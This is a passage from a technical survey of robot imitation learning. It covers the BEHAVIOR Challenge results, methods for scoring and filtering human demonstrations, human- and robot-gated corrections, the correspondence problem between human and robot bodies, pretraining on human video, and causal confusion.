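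### Building new tasks from known ones

In *Effects of social guidance on a robot learning sequences of policies*, Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut (2018) let a robot learn for itself which known tasks to combine. They call such a combination a *procedure*, meaning a sequence of results that the robot has already learned to achieve.

Their simulated robot arm learned five types of task on an interactive table. It could touch a chosen point, move either of two virtual objects, place both, or position the two so that the table made a particular sound. These tasks build on one another. To move an object, the robot touches where the object is and then where it should go. To make a sound, it moves the first object and then the second. If a procedure contained a result the robot had never produced, the robot used the nearest one it knew.

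The robot chose which task to practise, and whether to explore alone or ask a teacher, based on its recent progress divided by the assumed cost of each option. This cost was 10 units for a demonstrated movement and 5 for a suggested procedure. The suggestions came from simple rules, such as "put the first object here, then the second one there".

Two learners that explored without a teacher never moved an object. A third could request any of 102 recorded movements, which covered all the task types. The robot that used procedures had the suggestions and only 11 recorded movements, all for touching the table. It did slightly better overall than the learner with 102 recordings, and its advantage was clearest on the most complex tasks.

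This suggests that a teacher can replace many demonstrations of long tasks with a short description of their parts. But the evidence is limited, because Duminy and colleagues ran the method three times and each alternative only once. The robot also didn't check whether each subtask had worked before starting the next, so a failure could go unnoticed.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The largest recent test of long tasks is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does household chores. The 2026 round had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. For each task, teams received 200 demonstrations by people steering the simulated robot. The 20,000 demonstrations lasted 1,950 hours in total. At this rate, teaching 1,000 tasks would take 19,500 hours of recordings, almost three times the total in the earlier illustration.

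The 2025 round had half as many tasks, also with 200 demonstrations each. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the runner-up's report, puts the demonstrations' total length at over 1,200 hours, but He and colleagues give an average length that implies about 1,100.

The average demonstration in 2026 lasted just under six minutes and contained more than 10,000 actions, about ten times as many as ALOHA takes in 20 seconds. The robot had to finish within 1.5 times the average human time (the limit in 2025 was twice the human time). The ranking used the *Q-score*, which gives partial credit for the share of goal conditions the robot meets. The table shows results on hidden test cases.

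| Team and year | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, winner in 2025 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star, winner in 2026 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues), second in 2026 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber, third in 2026 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The two rounds are not directly comparable, but He and colleagues completed 38% of attempts in their own tests on the 50 older tasks. The 2025 winner had completed 11% in similar tests that allowed more time. The number of demonstrations per task had not changed, so much of the improvement came from better models and training. Both teams started from pretrained networks, and He and colleagues also trained theirs on the other 50 tasks.

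A robot can complete much of a task and still rarely finish it, because finishing requires every stage to succeed. In 30 attempts at sorting vegetables, He and colleagues' robot averaged 0.71 for partial success but finished the job only once. When putting away toys, it averaged 0.89 and finished 13 times out of 30.

Many of these failures occurred because the system was inconsistent, not because it was incapable of the task. When He and colleagues took the best result for each test case from all their earlier evaluations, complete success rose to 79.5%. This figure is optimistic because it includes lucky attempts and combines different settings.

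Larchenko and colleagues, who placed ninth, labelled the causes of each failure in videos of ten tasks. Poor dexterity caused about half of the failures in 2026, usually because the robot could not pick up or place an object accurately. Doing things in the wrong order accounted for 6.7 failures, down from 13 in 2025 (they split a failure with several causes equally among them). The robot also fell over less often. Dexterity errors did not decline, perhaps because more attempts now lasted long enough to reach the difficult movements.

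The most common problem was an ordinary short movement that failed somewhere in a long task. Many attempts ended after a single failed grasp, and the demonstrations included almost no recoveries. The policy still recovered sometimes, for example by picking up a beetroot it had dropped. Larchenko and colleagues saw this more often than with their 2025 policy and think that training on more tasks helped.

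They also tried adding examples of recovery. On the radio task, scripted recoveries raised the success rate from about 50% to between 60 and 75%. On the task of setting up a coffee station, people took control after failures and recorded 70 short corrections. The Q-score rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but this could have been chance. The team found no efficient way to collect such data for all 100 tasks.

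He and colleagues used a form of hierarchy to make common movements more reliable. They trained specialised versions of their policy for picking, placing, opening and closing, each on segments from many tasks. A separate network identified the current step and switched to the right version. The system completed 38% of tasks in this test, compared with 27% for an earlier version without the specialists, but other settings also differed between the two systems.

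### Adding a language model as planner

A language model can also take the high-level role, as in Physical Intelligence's coaching experiments with $\pi_{0.7}$. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews the robot's recent actions when a cloned policy runs into difficulty, then writes a correction, such as a change in how the gripper approaches a button. Other software checks the positions of the objects, and a small added network turns the correction into a change in the policy's movements. The robot can retry up to three times.

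The team trained the added network on existing demonstrations, without recording new ones, at moments where the policy's proposed action differed most from the teacher's. In one example from the BEHAVIOR radio task, the robot pressed the button after a correction, while the policy alone missed it in a separate attempt. One pair of attempts doesn't show how much the corrections help overall.

Larchenko and colleagues tried a similar system and found no gain that they could attribute to it. One language model monitored for problems, and a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, took control for short recoveries. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, all eight attempts scored zero. After each recovery, control went back to a cloned policy that could not do the step that needed precision.

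Results were much better when GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot throughout, using software tools to measure positions and move the arms. It first practised each task and compared its failures with human demonstrations. On 14 tasks where the cloned policy was weak, it had an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with the policy's 0.108. But a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements took, and cost tens of dollars. GPT-6 Astra still had trouble with pouring and precise placement, and sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

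Planning can fail as well. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models plan long household tasks. With the paper's planning system, even the best models, including the older GPT-5, met 59% of the goals and fully completed 16% of the tasks. Deciding when to switch between skills is also difficult. *ManiUnit* (2026) improved full-task success on two household activities by training separate skills and combining them, but still identifies this decision as an open problem.

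## How good and how patient must the teacher be?

The BEHAVIOR teams had trouble even with demonstrations that reached the goal. Operators kept moving after they had finished, and they seldom showed how to recover from a failed grasp. Recordings of the same task can differ in quality in several ways:

| Aspect | Typical fault | What a policy may learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The operator drops the object | To drop it in the same place |
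| Smoothness | The operator's hand shakes | A noisy version of the right movement |
| Pauses | The operator waits before starting | To stand still |
| Consistency | Different people use different methods | A mixture of methods |
| Recoveries | Nothing ever goes wrong | Nothing about what to do after a mistake |

A teacher may also know more than the robot. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who can see an object hidden from the robot's cameras. The operator's actions then depend on something missing from the recording, so the policy cannot predict them.

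Some methods work for a person but not for a policy that copies them. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) taught an ALOHA robot to pick a strawberry from a crowded breakfast platter. Every demonstration succeeded, but the policy was unreliable when it reached for the strawberry from above instead of from the side. An operator would have struggled to spot this in the recordings.

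### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to reach past a vase. In half the demonstrations its hand passes 20 cm to the left, and in the other half 20 cm to the right. As with the kiwi and the banana, a policy trained on squared error minimises its error by averaging the two, which here sends the hand straight into the vase. A clearer instruction would not help this time, because both routes are correct.

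The remedy is a policy that can represent several *modes*, or separate clusters of good actions. One way is to output a mixture of bell curves:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Each curve has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$. For the vase, training can place one centre at −20 cm and another at +20 cm, each with a weight of one half, and the robot then picks a side. Diffusion policies do the same without a fixed number of curves.

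The robot also has to stick to its choice. If it chooses again at every step, it may waver in front of the vase. Action chunking helps by committing the robot to one route for a while. A memory of recent observations also helps because it shows which direction the robot has already taken.

### One skilled operator or six mixed ones

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the standard study of teacher skill. It introduced robomimic, a set of tasks that researchers still use to test new methods. Six people steered simulated robots remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. One experienced operator also recorded a separate set of 200.

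The table shows success rates for placing a square nut on a rod, for policies with and without a memory of recent observations.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27% | 45% |
| Two experienced | 100 | 59% | 66% |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 200 | 29% | 55% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 47% | 73% |
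| Adequate and experienced | 200 | 57% | 74% |
| All six | 300 | 53% | 78% |
| One experienced | 200 | 79% | 84% |

With both kinds of policy, training on 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair gave better results than training on 200 from the other four people. The 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator also gave better results than the 300 from all six. On this task, then, a skilled teacher reduced the recording work by more than half.

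Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered success from 59% to 47% for a policy without memory, but raised it from 66% to 73% for one with memory. Whether weak demonstrations do harm therefore depends partly on the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people do not act only on what they see at that moment, so a policy with memory may fit their behaviour better. Removing the policy's ability to represent several modes also cut success on a two-armed task with mixed operators, by 58% in relative terms.

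The demonstrators' skill mattered much less on an easier task, moving a drink can between bins. The policy with memory succeeded 92% of the time after learning from the inexperienced pair and 99% after learning from the experienced pair. All these figures average the best version of the policy from each of three training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

### What made a fishing teacher useful

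A good teacher also has to choose what to demonstrate. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that cast a fishing line at targets on the water. The robot mostly practised alone, but after every 30 attempts it received one demonstration, which it imitated five times with small variations. It made 5,000 attempts in total, and the researchers measured how close it could get to 358 targets.

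They compared demonstrations from three teachers. The first used movements chosen at random from those that earlier robots had learned. The second used only the learned movements that gave the same result each time. The third was a person who recorded 127 casts by steering the simulated arm with a physical robot.

The person's demonstrations helped more than the randomly chosen ones, although they were harder for the robot to reproduce. A learner that only watched did better with either of the robot teachers than with the person. Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute the advantage of the person's demonstrations to their regularity. Each joint followed the same simple curve, scaled to suit the target, which made it easier for the robot to work out movements for targets between those demonstrated.

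The researchers then split the person's demonstrations in two. Casts to the half of the water that was hard to reach helped about as much as the full set. With only the casts to the easy half, the robot did worse than when practising without a teacher, because it kept exploring the area around the demonstrations and neglected the rest.

The experiment had only one human teacher, and the learner was not a cloned policy. Showing only easy cases would probably do more harm in plain cloning, because the robot could not discover the hard ones by itself. The advice to be regular can be reconciled with Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that a very consistent teacher can provide poor data, if the teacher varies the situations but responds to each one consistently.

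### Scoring and filtering demonstrations

Hejna and colleagues' score for demonstrations, DemInf, rewards this combination. It estimates how much the situation $S$ reveals about the action $A$, a quantity called *mutual information*:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

The first term measures how varied the actions are overall. The second measures how uncertain the action remains once the situation is known. A teacher who always did the same thing would be perfectly predictable but would score zero, because both terms would be zero.

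Filtering with this score improved success on robomimic tasks by 5 to 10%. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the best-scoring half, even though half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. Hejna and colleagues suspect that this harder task needed the extra data, even though much of it was poor. The score also tends to favour long pauses, because standing still is easy to predict.

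**Learning from the robot's own attempts.** Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, uses rollouts to find the demonstrations that the robot cannot copy reliably:

1. The computer trains a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. The robot makes a number of attempts with versions of the policy saved at different points in training, and someone or something records which attempts succeed.
3. A small network learns to tell the robot positions seen in successful attempts from those seen in failures.
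4. The computer discards demonstrations that resemble the failures and trains a new policy on the rest.

This raised average success from 80% to 94% on robomimic's nut task, using a mix of human and scripted demonstrations. Average success was still 92% when the small network was trained on only ten attempts per saved version. On four tasks with a real ALOHA robot, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, full success rose from zero to 20%.

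The real-robot tests used 100 to 125 attempts per task. At Cowling's pace of 50 seconds each, 100 attempts take about 1.4 hours, or 1,400 hours for 1,000 tasks. A team that already planned to test its policies would spend some of that time anyway.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the robot's attempts, but estimates how the policy's success would change if training gave slightly more weight to a particular demonstration. A demonstration scores low if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

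One of their tests shows why good-looking demonstrations can be misleading. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. A policy trained on demonstrations selected by CUPID picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower quality, and a policy trained on its selection still slid the bin.

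How many demonstrations a team can discard depends on the task. For lifting a cube, Agia and colleagues needed only about 15% of the robomimic demonstrations. On the nut task, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse. On the two-armed task, their method combined with a quality score did better than a standard diffusion policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

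The team had to collect all 300 demonstrations before it could find the useful ones, so such results do not mean that people could have recorded only a third as many. Filtering saves teaching time only if the next operators learn from it what to do, such as approaching strawberries from the side.

Measuring a demonstration's smoothness takes less work because it requires no rollouts. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% improvement on the same two-armed task after keeping the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations. But *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that path length and jerkiness were inconsistent guides to quality across tasks.

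In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) spoiled 40% of a set of clean demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task. In one experiment, the movements were made shaky or the recordings were cut short. In another, the gripper let go of the object halfway. Each policy trained on 150 demonstrations.

| Training data | Success with shaky or shortened demonstrations | Success with dropped objects |
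|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 55% | 36% |
| Filtered by smoothness | 70% | 27% |
| Filtered for unusual action statistics | 71% | 35% |
| Filtered for unusual paths | Not reported | 48% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 72% | 63% |

A robot can drop an object while moving smoothly, and the faulty demonstrations scored higher for smoothness than the good ones. Only scores that tracked where the arm and object went could detect the drops, and the best of these recovered less than half of the lost success. The simulation was simple and each result is an average of three runs, with large variation between runs in the first column, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

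### When clean demonstrations are too clean

Demonstrations of recovery are scarce even before anyone filters the data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RaC* that only 3.68% of the episodes they studied in DROID, a large public dataset, contained recovery behaviour. They argue that this scarcity is one reason success levels off. Even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, a leading policy put a T-shirt on a hanger in only about 75% of attempts.

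Filtering could make the shortage worse. A recovery is an unusual detour, often slow and jerky, so a score that favours short, smooth or predictable demonstrations would probably rank it low. Chen and colleagues warn that their filter may reduce the range of situations a policy can handle. They recommend it for the final stage of training on a task, not for pretraining.

A policy trained on a recording of a dropped cup may learn to drop cups, so keeping every bad recording is not a solution either. The useful part of such a recording is the operator's response after the mistake. A team can keep that part and cut the actions that caused the mistake, but a person or a program has to mark where the response begins.

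### Can a copier beat its teacher?

Bedi writes that an imitating policy "can only be as good as the demonstrations it copies". This is true of mistakes that all the demonstrations share. If every teacher grips a spoon by its slippery edge, more recordings will only reinforce that grip. It is also true of abilities that nobody demonstrates, such as folding faster than any of the teachers.

Random mistakes are different because they can cancel out. Suppose that at some point in a task the best wrist angle is 40 degrees. Each teacher has a personal habit that puts the angle off by typically 3 degrees, in either direction, and each demonstration adds a random wobble of typically 6 degrees. With $m$ teachers who each give $n$ demonstrations, the expected squared error of the average angle is:

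$$\frac{3^2}{m} + \frac{6^2}{mn}$$

One teacher giving 100 demonstrations produces a typical error of 3.1 degrees, nearly all of it from that teacher's habits. Ten teachers giving ten demonstrations each produce a typical error of 1.1 degrees for the same amount of work. One of the ten may happen to have a smaller error at this point in the task, but is unlikely to be the most accurate throughout. A policy that learns the average can therefore do better than any of its teachers.

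This works only if the teachers' errors are independent and centred on the right action, and if everyone uses the same method. Averaging people who pass the vase on different sides makes things worse. The policy must also output the centre of the teachers' actions, because reproducing their full spread would reproduce the errors too.

Robomimic's results only weakly support pooling demonstrations from different operators. Combining demonstrations from the inexperienced and adequate pairs produced a better policy than using either pair's alone, but it also doubled the number of demonstrations. With the number held at 200, the single experienced operator's demonstrations produced a better policy than any mixture did, so real operators evidently differ in more than random error.

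There is clearer evidence that a policy can succeed more often than the demonstrations it was trained on. In one test by Mandlekar and colleagues, an operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. A policy that copied these demonstrations perfectly would have succeeded half the time, but the policy with memory succeeded in 70% of attempts. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers reported results for the best version of the policy from each training run.

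Selecting which demonstrations to keep can have a similar effect. If an operator spills coffee in a third of attempts and deletes those recordings, the policy is trained only on the clean pours. It may then spill less often than the operator, provided the spills came from something the operator did differently and not from bad luck.

In practice, most policies perform far below this ceiling. Bedi's scripted teacher succeeded essentially every time, yet the policies trained on its clean demonstrations succeeded in 63 to 72% of attempts. The policies had only a rough estimate of the object's position, while the teacher had the exact position.

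### A working day at the controls

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. He works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells robot training data. After each pour he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He deletes the attempts in which he spills. He says the repetition "can cause some discomfort". The job also takes judgement, because he has to think of new arrangements of the counter and the mug.

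China does similar work on a larger scale. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes a company where hundreds of young workers wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. A project leader quoted in eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* says trainers may repeat one action tens of thousands of times. China Daily (2026) reports plans for a site in Fujian province where robots will work 24 hours a day under human control.

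Much of a trainer's working time yields no usable data. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) reports that a trainer in Hubei province gets about three and a half hours of usable recordings from an eight-hour day, or 44% of his time, and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. If that share were typical, the 6,700 hours of demonstrations in the earlier illustration would take about 15,000 hours of work.

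The controls are part of the problem. Hu and colleagues note that many projects have used desktop controllers or smartphones, which take a long time to master and make it hard to turn the robot's wrist. Some equipment lets the operator feel the forces on the robot, but it is specialised and adds to the cost. Without it, the operator has to judge by sight whether, for example, a plug has caught on the edge of its socket.

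People who demonstrate with their own hands don't need these controls, but recording can still get in the way of other work. A data supplier told Rest of World, in the article republished by Scroll.in, that some factory owners are reluctant to let their staff record demonstrations because they fear it will slow work down.

These accounts make fatigue seem likely but do not measure it. It is unclear how much the usable share of recordings falls over a shift, or whether policies trained on data from the last hour do worse than those trained on data from the first. A data company could find out at little extra cost by comparing recordings from the start and end of the day.

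### Who decides when to step in?

Teachers can spend less time demonstrating what a robot already does well if they correct its attempts. In the original form of DAgger, the teacher gives the right action for every situation the robot's policy reached. This is awkward for a person, who would have to say exactly how far each joint should turn without seeing the effect.

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the teacher decides when to take over. As in the BC-Z project, the teacher watches the robot, takes the controls when it gets into trouble and hands them back afterwards.

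In HG-DAgger, an operator who takes over usually tries to complete the step from wherever the robot got stuck. In RaC, Hu and colleagues have the operator first move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the step from there. The recording ends once the step is complete, so the operator does not demonstrate later stages that may already work.

The teacher should also demonstrate moving backwards, even though it undoes progress, because a policy that can return to a starting position can try again. Moving backwards is often easier to learn than the step itself because it requires less precision. To hang up a shirt, the robot has to put the hanger into the collar precisely, but it can start with the shirt lying on the table in many different ways.

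On three real-world two-armed tasks, including hanging a shirt and sealing a container, RaC did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections and than collecting more full demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also report that RaC beat the earlier state of the art with a tenth of the data-collection time, but the earlier results came from another project's work on similar tasks, so differences in equipment may account for some of the gain.

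The drawback of human gating is that somebody has to watch constantly, and each correction takes more watching as the policy improves. If an attempt lasts $L$ minutes and a share $f$ of attempts needs help, the person watches for about $L/f$ minutes per correction. With one-minute attempts, that is two minutes when half the attempts need help, but 20 minutes when 5% do.

People can stage failures instead of waiting for them to happen. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up common failures and show the recovery with their own hands while a camera records their view. This produced more than ten times as much valid recovery data per hour of work as teleoperation. The method uses these recordings to learn the direction of the correction, not the robot's exact movements.

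**Robot-gated** schemes let the robot request help, so one person can supervise several robots. A common approach is to train several policies on the same demonstrations and have the robot request help when their proposed actions differ too much. In a *budgeted* version, engineers adjust this disagreement threshold so that the robot requests help no more often than the person can manage, for example in 5% of attempts.

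Each call also takes switching time, because the person has to look up, work out what has happened and take hold of the controls. Suppose an attempt lasts 60 seconds, each correction takes 10 and switching takes 20. If the robot calls once per attempt, the person spends 30 seconds on it, half as long as watching throughout. If it calls three times, the person spends 90 seconds, which is longer than watching the whole attempt.

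Engineers can reduce the number of switches between robot and operator by using two thresholds. The robot asks for help when disagreement is high, but takes back control only when disagreement has fallen well below that level. Better controls also help. Hu and colleagues modified ordinary virtual-reality controllers so that an operator can take over at once, without first moving the controllers to match the position of the robot's arms.

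A robot that decides for itself when to ask for help may also fail to ask. In the recycling-bin test, most of the demonstrations showed sliding, and the change in weight was invisible. Several policies trained on that data would probably all have predicted sliding, so the robot would not have asked for help before it failed.

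## What if the learner's body differs from the teacher's?

People work much faster with their own hands than through a robot's controls, and they can record themselves without a robot. However, a robot cannot directly copy what they did, because it usually has fewer fingers, its arms have different lengths and joints, and its cameras may miss things the person saw. These differences cause the correspondence problem, which Nguyen and colleagues listed among the limits of learning from a teacher.

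### What counts as a match?

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define the correspondence problem for animals, robots and software alike. A learner watches a teacher pass through a series of subgoals. Starting from a matching situation, the learner must find and carry out actions with its own body that take it through matching subgoals.

Even similar bodies can often be matched in more than one reasonable way. If two people face each other and one raises her left arm, the other could copy her by raising his left arm or, as in a mirror, his right. When the bodies differ, only some of the parts may match. A robot without legs can still copy a wave. In experiments, dolphins that imitated people used their tails in place of legs.

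Let $x$ be a situation the learner is in and $y$ one the teacher is in. Let $s$ and $t$ be sequences of actions by the learner and the teacher, and write $xs$ for the situation the learner reaches by carrying out $s$ from $x$. A correspondence pairs up situations and action sequences so that:

$$\text{if } x \text{ matches } y \text{ and } s \text{ matches } t, \text{ then } xs \text{ matches } yt$$

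In other words, matching actions from matching situations must lead to matching situations. The definition pairs whole sequences because the learner may need several actions to do what the teacher does in one. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn illustrate this with simulated chess pieces that imitate one another. A knight can copy a queen's move of two squares to the right by jumping twice, but its first jump lands well off the queen's path.

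Whether the detour matters depends on how the mismatch is measured. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the teacher's behaviour into $k$ segments and add up a penalty $d$ for each:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, t_i),\,(x_i, s_i)\big)$$

The penalty can compare the actions, the resulting situations or both. If $k = 1$ and the penalty ignores actions, only the end result counts, and the knight's copy is perfect.

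Suppose a person grasps a cup with five fingers and lifts it 20 cm, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to copy this.

| What has to match | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Turns its joints by the same angles and closes its gripper by the same proportion | It misses the cup |
| States | Puts its two fingers where the person's thumb and index finger were | The cup slips or tilts without the other three fingers |
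| Effects | Raises the cup 20 cm with any grip that works | It holds the rim, with one finger in the drink |

Copying actions can fail even when the conversion looks sensible. If a person's thumb and index finger can open to 12 cm and the cup is 8 cm wide, they are two-thirds open when they touch it. A gripper that opens to 14 cm and copies that fraction would stop at 9.3 cm, without touching the cup. Copying joint angles can fail in a similar way when arm lengths differ. If the person's arm is 60 cm long and the robot's has the same proportions but is 80 cm long, copying the person's reach to a cup 45 cm away would take the gripper 60 cm out, 15 cm past the cup.

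Behavioural cloning compares the robot's actions with the teacher's, so someone has to convert the teacher's movements into robot actions before training. Matching only the effect of those movements avoids this conversion, but the robot then has to find its own movements by planning or practice.

In *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn had a simulated arm learn by trial and error to convert another arm's movements into its own. The teacher arm could have a different number of joints, and it left a trail of paint as it moved. The learner tried random movements and stored the ones that best matched each of the teacher's. The researchers could score a match by the arm's pose, the change in its joint angles or the paint, and they warn that this choice can completely change the learner's behaviour.

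### Ways to record a teacher

A human teacher's actions go through two conversions before a robot can copy them. First, the recording device turns them into data and loses some information. A camera doesn't measure how hard a hand presses, for example, and a cup may hide the fingers behind it. Software then turns the data into actions for the robot's body. Some recording methods need less conversion than others.

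| Method | What it avoids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Nearly all conversion, since the actions are the robot's own | A robot and an operator for every hour of data, and slow movements, often without a sense of touch |
| Guiding the robot's arms by hand, as in *Flash ALOHA* | The same, and the teacher can feel resistance | A robot, and a teacher beside it who may get in the cameras' way; impractical for a hand with many joints |
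| Hand-held gripper | The robot, and the difference between fingers and gripper | Software to work out the gripper's position; the robot's arm may be unable to follow the same path |
| Gloves and motion trackers | The robot, and most of the guesswork about finger positions | Special equipment, and a conversion to the robot's hand |
| Ordinary video | The robot and all special equipment | Both conversions in full, with estimated hand positions and no record of force |

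People also move faster than the robots they teleoperate. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 45,000 separate movement recordings in 100 hours of first-person video and only 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. The recordings average 8 seconds for people and 45 for robots, although the two sources may divide tasks into recordings differently. Generalist, a robotics company that records people with wearable devices, attributes the slowness of teleoperation to delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators of many-fingered robot hands also slow down to protect the hardware.

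So much more human data exists because it is faster and cheaper to collect. *HumanScale* puts all public robot data at about 20,000 hours, while a single collection of video from factory workers exceeds 100,000. Data recorded with hand-held grippers has reached a similar scale. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that Xiaomi pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings, then on over 10,000 hours of data from various robots.

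### Turning video into robot actions

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, converted 20,854 hours of first-person video, most of it from ordinary homes, shops and workplaces. Software estimated how the wearer's head moved and where 21 points on each hand were. With $W_t$ as the position and orientation of the wrist at time $t$, the arm's action is the wrist's movement since the start of a short sequence:

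$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t$$

This removes the effect of where the person was standing. For the fingers, an optimiser searched for joint angles that fitted a 22-joint robot hand to the 21 points without exceeding the joints' limits.

They also tried simpler versions. Policies pretrained on wrist movements alone did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Fingertip positions worked better on some tasks but were unreliable, because small errors in them could produce implausible joint angles. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, converting to joint angles early gave a more reliable match than matching the fingertips' state and working out the joint angles later.

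Combining videos from several sources adds work. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 104,289 hours of video and kept 50,000. They removed footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped or little was happening. The sources also used different coordinates, so raising a hand counted as a positive movement in one dataset and a negative one in another.

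To measure how much this processing helps, the team pretrained policies on 1,000 hours of human data in different ways. They fine-tuned each policy on 50 demonstrations per task from RoboTwin, a public set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The last column of the table shows results with clutter and changes in lighting and table height, in addition to the new backgrounds.

| Pretraining data | Familiar scenes | New backgrounds | Everything varied |
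|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 72.0% | 43.2% | 18.0% |
| Matched coordinates | 77.5% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| Video only | 70.4% | 13.0% | 3.6% |
| Video, with hand movements for half of it | 75.2% | 34.8% | 16.3% |

The upper and lower pairs used different footage, so only comparisons within a pair are fair. Elsewhere in the study, ten times as much human video raised success with new backgrounds by about 16 points. Matching the coordinates added nine points, about the gain that nearly four times as much video would have given.

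Some developers try to do without hand positions. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses *latent actions*: a network compresses the change between video frames into a few numbers that stand in for the missing action. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) uses latent actions for clips where the estimated hand positions are unreliable, and notes that simply pooling human and robot data can make a policy worse. The *Open-HumanWAM* results suggest that video alone is a weak substitute for movements, but other studies found more benefit. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that pretraining on video without any action labels improved a robot's results. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a relative improvement of over 42% on unseen tasks from 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot.

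### When the teacher knows more than the robot

Even if the teacher's movements are converted perfectly to the robot's body, the robot may lack information that the teacher had. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a hidden object. Suppose a teacher watches someone hide a key under one of two bowls, then lifts the correct bowl. If the recordings start after the key is hidden, they show the teacher lifting the left bowl about half the time for no visible reason. A policy that copies this perfectly finds the key in about half of its attempts. The robot could always succeed by lifting the other bowl when the first is empty, but the teacher never had to, so no demonstration shows it.

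Extra information can mislead a policy too. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a policy can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. When the policy drives, nobody has braked yet, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it.

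The training loss may not reveal the problem. Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every 40, and the computer stores 50 records a second. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous record is wrong only twice in every 2,000 records, once when braking starts and once when it stops. It is 99.9% accurate on the recordings, even though it never starts braking on its own.

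De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Policies trained with this extra information played worse. A memory of recent observations can cause similar trouble because it shows what the teacher was just doing, although in robomimic the policies with memory mostly did better than those without.

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light accompanies braking in all of them. The learner needs situations where one occurs without the other. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of cues, then used a limited number of attempts or questions to the teacher to find out which cues to keep. DAgger can also help, because its labels cover the moments when the policy should have braked but didn't.

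Differences in cameras also reduced success in *Open-HumanWAM*. Most first-person video comes from a single head camera, while many robots also have a camera on each wrist. Adding the wrist cameras during fine-tuning barely changed success in familiar scenes, but with new backgrounds success fell from 46% to 34%. A version of the network that predicts future video before choosing its actions fell only from 62% to 60%. Training that version on about 1,000 hours of human video with wrist cameras before fine-tuning raised this to 61%. A difference in sensors can therefore also require its own set of human recordings.

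### How far human recordings have taken robots

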